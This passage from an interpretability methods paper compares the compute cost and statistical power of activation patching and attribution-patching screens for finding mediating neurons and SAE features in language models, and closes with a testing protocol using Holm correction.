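Zhang and colleagues timed patching and attribution patching on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, using one L40S graphics card. For one IOI prompt, patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 125 seconds, or about 8.7 milliseconds per neuron, while attribution patching took 0.29 seconds. Patching the whole layer took 53 seconds on fact completion and 69 seconds on subject–verb agreement.

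Counting runs understates how long gradient screens take relative to patching, because a graphics card can process many patched runs at once. On these timings, screening one prompt takes as long as patching 33 to 75 neurons, rather than the three expected from counting runs. Screening is still much faster than patching every neuron in the layer.

These rates give rough times for the designs with 80% power, assuming that patching an SAE feature takes as long as patching a neuron. The Qwen3-32B column uses Zhang and colleagues' timings of about 21 milliseconds per patch and 0.87 seconds per screened prompt for that model on four cards.

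| Design | Prompts | Gemma-2-9B, one card | Qwen3-32B, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch all 24,576 features | 743 | 44 hours | 4.4 days |
| Screen and patch 100 on the same prompts, correct for all | 743 | 14 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Screen, then patch 100 on new prompts, correct for 100 | 922 | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |

The true times are probably longer, since Zhang and colleagues say that patching takes the most compute for sparse features. Even so, a well-funded group could patch every feature in one SAE. Searching a whole model is harder. Testing all of the roughly 602,000 neurons in Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers with 80% power would take one card about 56 days, while screening them all and patching the top 100 at the same threshold would take less than half an hour.

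The two screened designs differ by only five minutes of computing time on Gemma-2-9B, so the choice between them should depend more on how many prompts are available and how freely the researcher wants to explore. Exploration matters because a whole-family correction has to cover everything the researcher considered.

Other studies report similar gaps in running time. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a patching-based circuit search on GPT-2 Large took about five hours for a single IOI prompt, while gradient methods took under ten seconds. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a smaller difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where patching took 90 minutes on a set of reading questions and a propagation-based score took 129 seconds.

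The time that screening saves depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a base model's weights with the corresponding weights from a version trained to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, exact tests of every attention head took 18 minutes, and exact tests of every neuron took 5.6 days. A gradient estimate took about five seconds in both cases.

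### How good the screens are

The calculations so far assume that a gradient screen ranks features as well as patching would. Sun and colleagues compared the 1,000 neurons their gradient estimate ranked highest with the 1,000 that had the largest exact effects. The overlap was 80% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 53% in one with 8 billion and 49% in one with 13 billion. For the top 20 attention heads, the overlap was 66% to 68% in all three models. These figures come from replacing weights, so they may not hold for replacing activations.

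Zhang and Wang found that, on a task about completing a range of years, the top five GPT-2 heads under attribution patching overlapped 70% with the top five under activation patching. Their second-order correction, in five steps, raised the overlap to 83%. On indirect object identification (IOI), attribution patching recovered 19 of the top 20 heads.

The results look much better when the shortlist is longer than the set of components the researcher wants to find. Zhang and colleagues patched at most a few hundred of a layer's neurons on each prompt, mostly those with the largest gradient estimates, and found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B. Comparing two lists of equal length is a stricter test, because a component that falls just below the cut-off counts as a miss.

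All these studies compare the screen with effects measured on a given set of prompts, not with true average effects over a population. Still, they show how much power a poor screen could lose. If a screen dropped 47% of the mediators regardless of their strength, the power of the whole-family design with 500 prompts would fall from 45% to about 24%, which is lower than the 31% from splitting the prompts and using an accurate screen.

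A researcher can improve the screen or lengthen the shortlist, and the second is often the better use of computation. On an H100 card, Zhang and colleagues found that one of the calculations behind the second-order correction took as long as 15 exact patches. For a layer of Gemma-2-9B on an IOI prompt, correcting 256 neurons this way took 18.7 seconds, while patching the top-ranked neurons took 2.6 seconds and left a slightly smaller overall error.

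If the test uses new prompts, expanding the shortlist from 100 to 1,000 features raises the number of test prompts per feature from 427 to 560. The 560,000 patched runs would take about 80 minutes at the Gemma-2-9B rate. With a whole-family correction, a longer shortlist doesn't change the threshold, so the only drawback is the extra computation.

### Checking what the screen rejected

Good results on the shortlist don't show that the screen worked well on the features it dropped. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the gradient estimates of unpatched neurons using the typical error among the highest-ranked ones, the estimates got worse in eight of nine settings. They had more success with a sample of 64 neurons, drawn equally from eight groups ranked by estimated effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the correction from this sample reduced average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time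 patching more top-ranked neurons.

The researcher should therefore also patch a random sample of the features that the screen rejected. With a sample of 300, the simplest approach is to add them to the shortlist of 100 and correct for all 400. Any rejected feature that passes is then a valid finding. The number of prompts needed for 80% power rises only from 427 to 508, but the number of patched runs rises to about 203,000, several times as many as for the shortlist alone.

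The sample can reveal that a screen is failing badly but can't rule out missed mediators. If none of the 300 sampled features passes the test, the researcher can be 95% confident that less than about 1.2% of the rejected features have effects of the assumed size, which still allows for about 300 missed mediators. If one passes, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 100. The random-subset method of Kramár and colleagues instead gives an upper limit on the size of the largest missed effect.

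### Planning for a minimum effect

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the smallest effect the researcher wants to report. With a minimum-effect null, the 0.2 in the formula becomes the difference between the true effect and the minimum. If the minimum is 0.1 standard deviations, a feature with an effect of 0.2 needs 2,970 prompts at the whole-family threshold, or 1,708 on a shortlist of 100. Both are four times the number needed for a test against zero.

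The formula also requires an estimate of the standard deviation, which the researcher can get from the screening prompts. For scores that always lie between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a formula that needs no such estimate. To measure K components to within ±ε, with a total error rate of α, the number of prompts is

n = ln(2K/α) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05 and α of 5%, the formula gives 738 prompts for one component and 2,760 for 24,576 components. These numbers are usually higher than necessary because the formula assumes the scores are as variable as possible. The formula applies only when the sample size is fixed in advance.

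The test also needs enough prompts to detect the effects of the shortlisted features. Guo and colleagues, who were estimating effects rather than controlling an error rate, used 80% of their prompts to choose features and 20% to evaluate them, which left an average of about 160 evaluation prompts for each of their eleven tasks. With ten shortlisted features per task, a familywise test on 160 prompts would have 48% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Splitting the prompts evenly would raise the power to 92%, but might make the shortlist less accurate.

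### A protocol

These calculations suggest the following procedure for a search based on patching:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the family of candidate features, the intervention, the output score, the direction of the effect and the smallest effect worth reporting.
2. Divide the prompts into a screening set and a test set of roughly equal size, with no object or template in both. Use the screening set to estimate the standard deviation, and work out how many test prompts are needed.
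3. Rank every feature on the screening set with attribution patching or one of its successors. Shortlist several times as many features as there are likely to be mediators.
4. Draw a random sample of the rejected features and add it to the list.
5. Patch every feature on the list on the test set, and apply Holm's procedure to all their p-values together.
6. If there are too few prompts to divide, screen and test on all of them. Apply Holm's procedure to the whole family, with a p-value of 1 for every feature left unpatched.
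7. Report the size of the original family, the length of the shortlist, the number of prompts in each set, and how many of the randomly sampled features passed. Asiaee's checklist adds the population of prompts and the distribution of interventions. It also asks researchers who scan many components without a correction to say that their intervals are optimistic.
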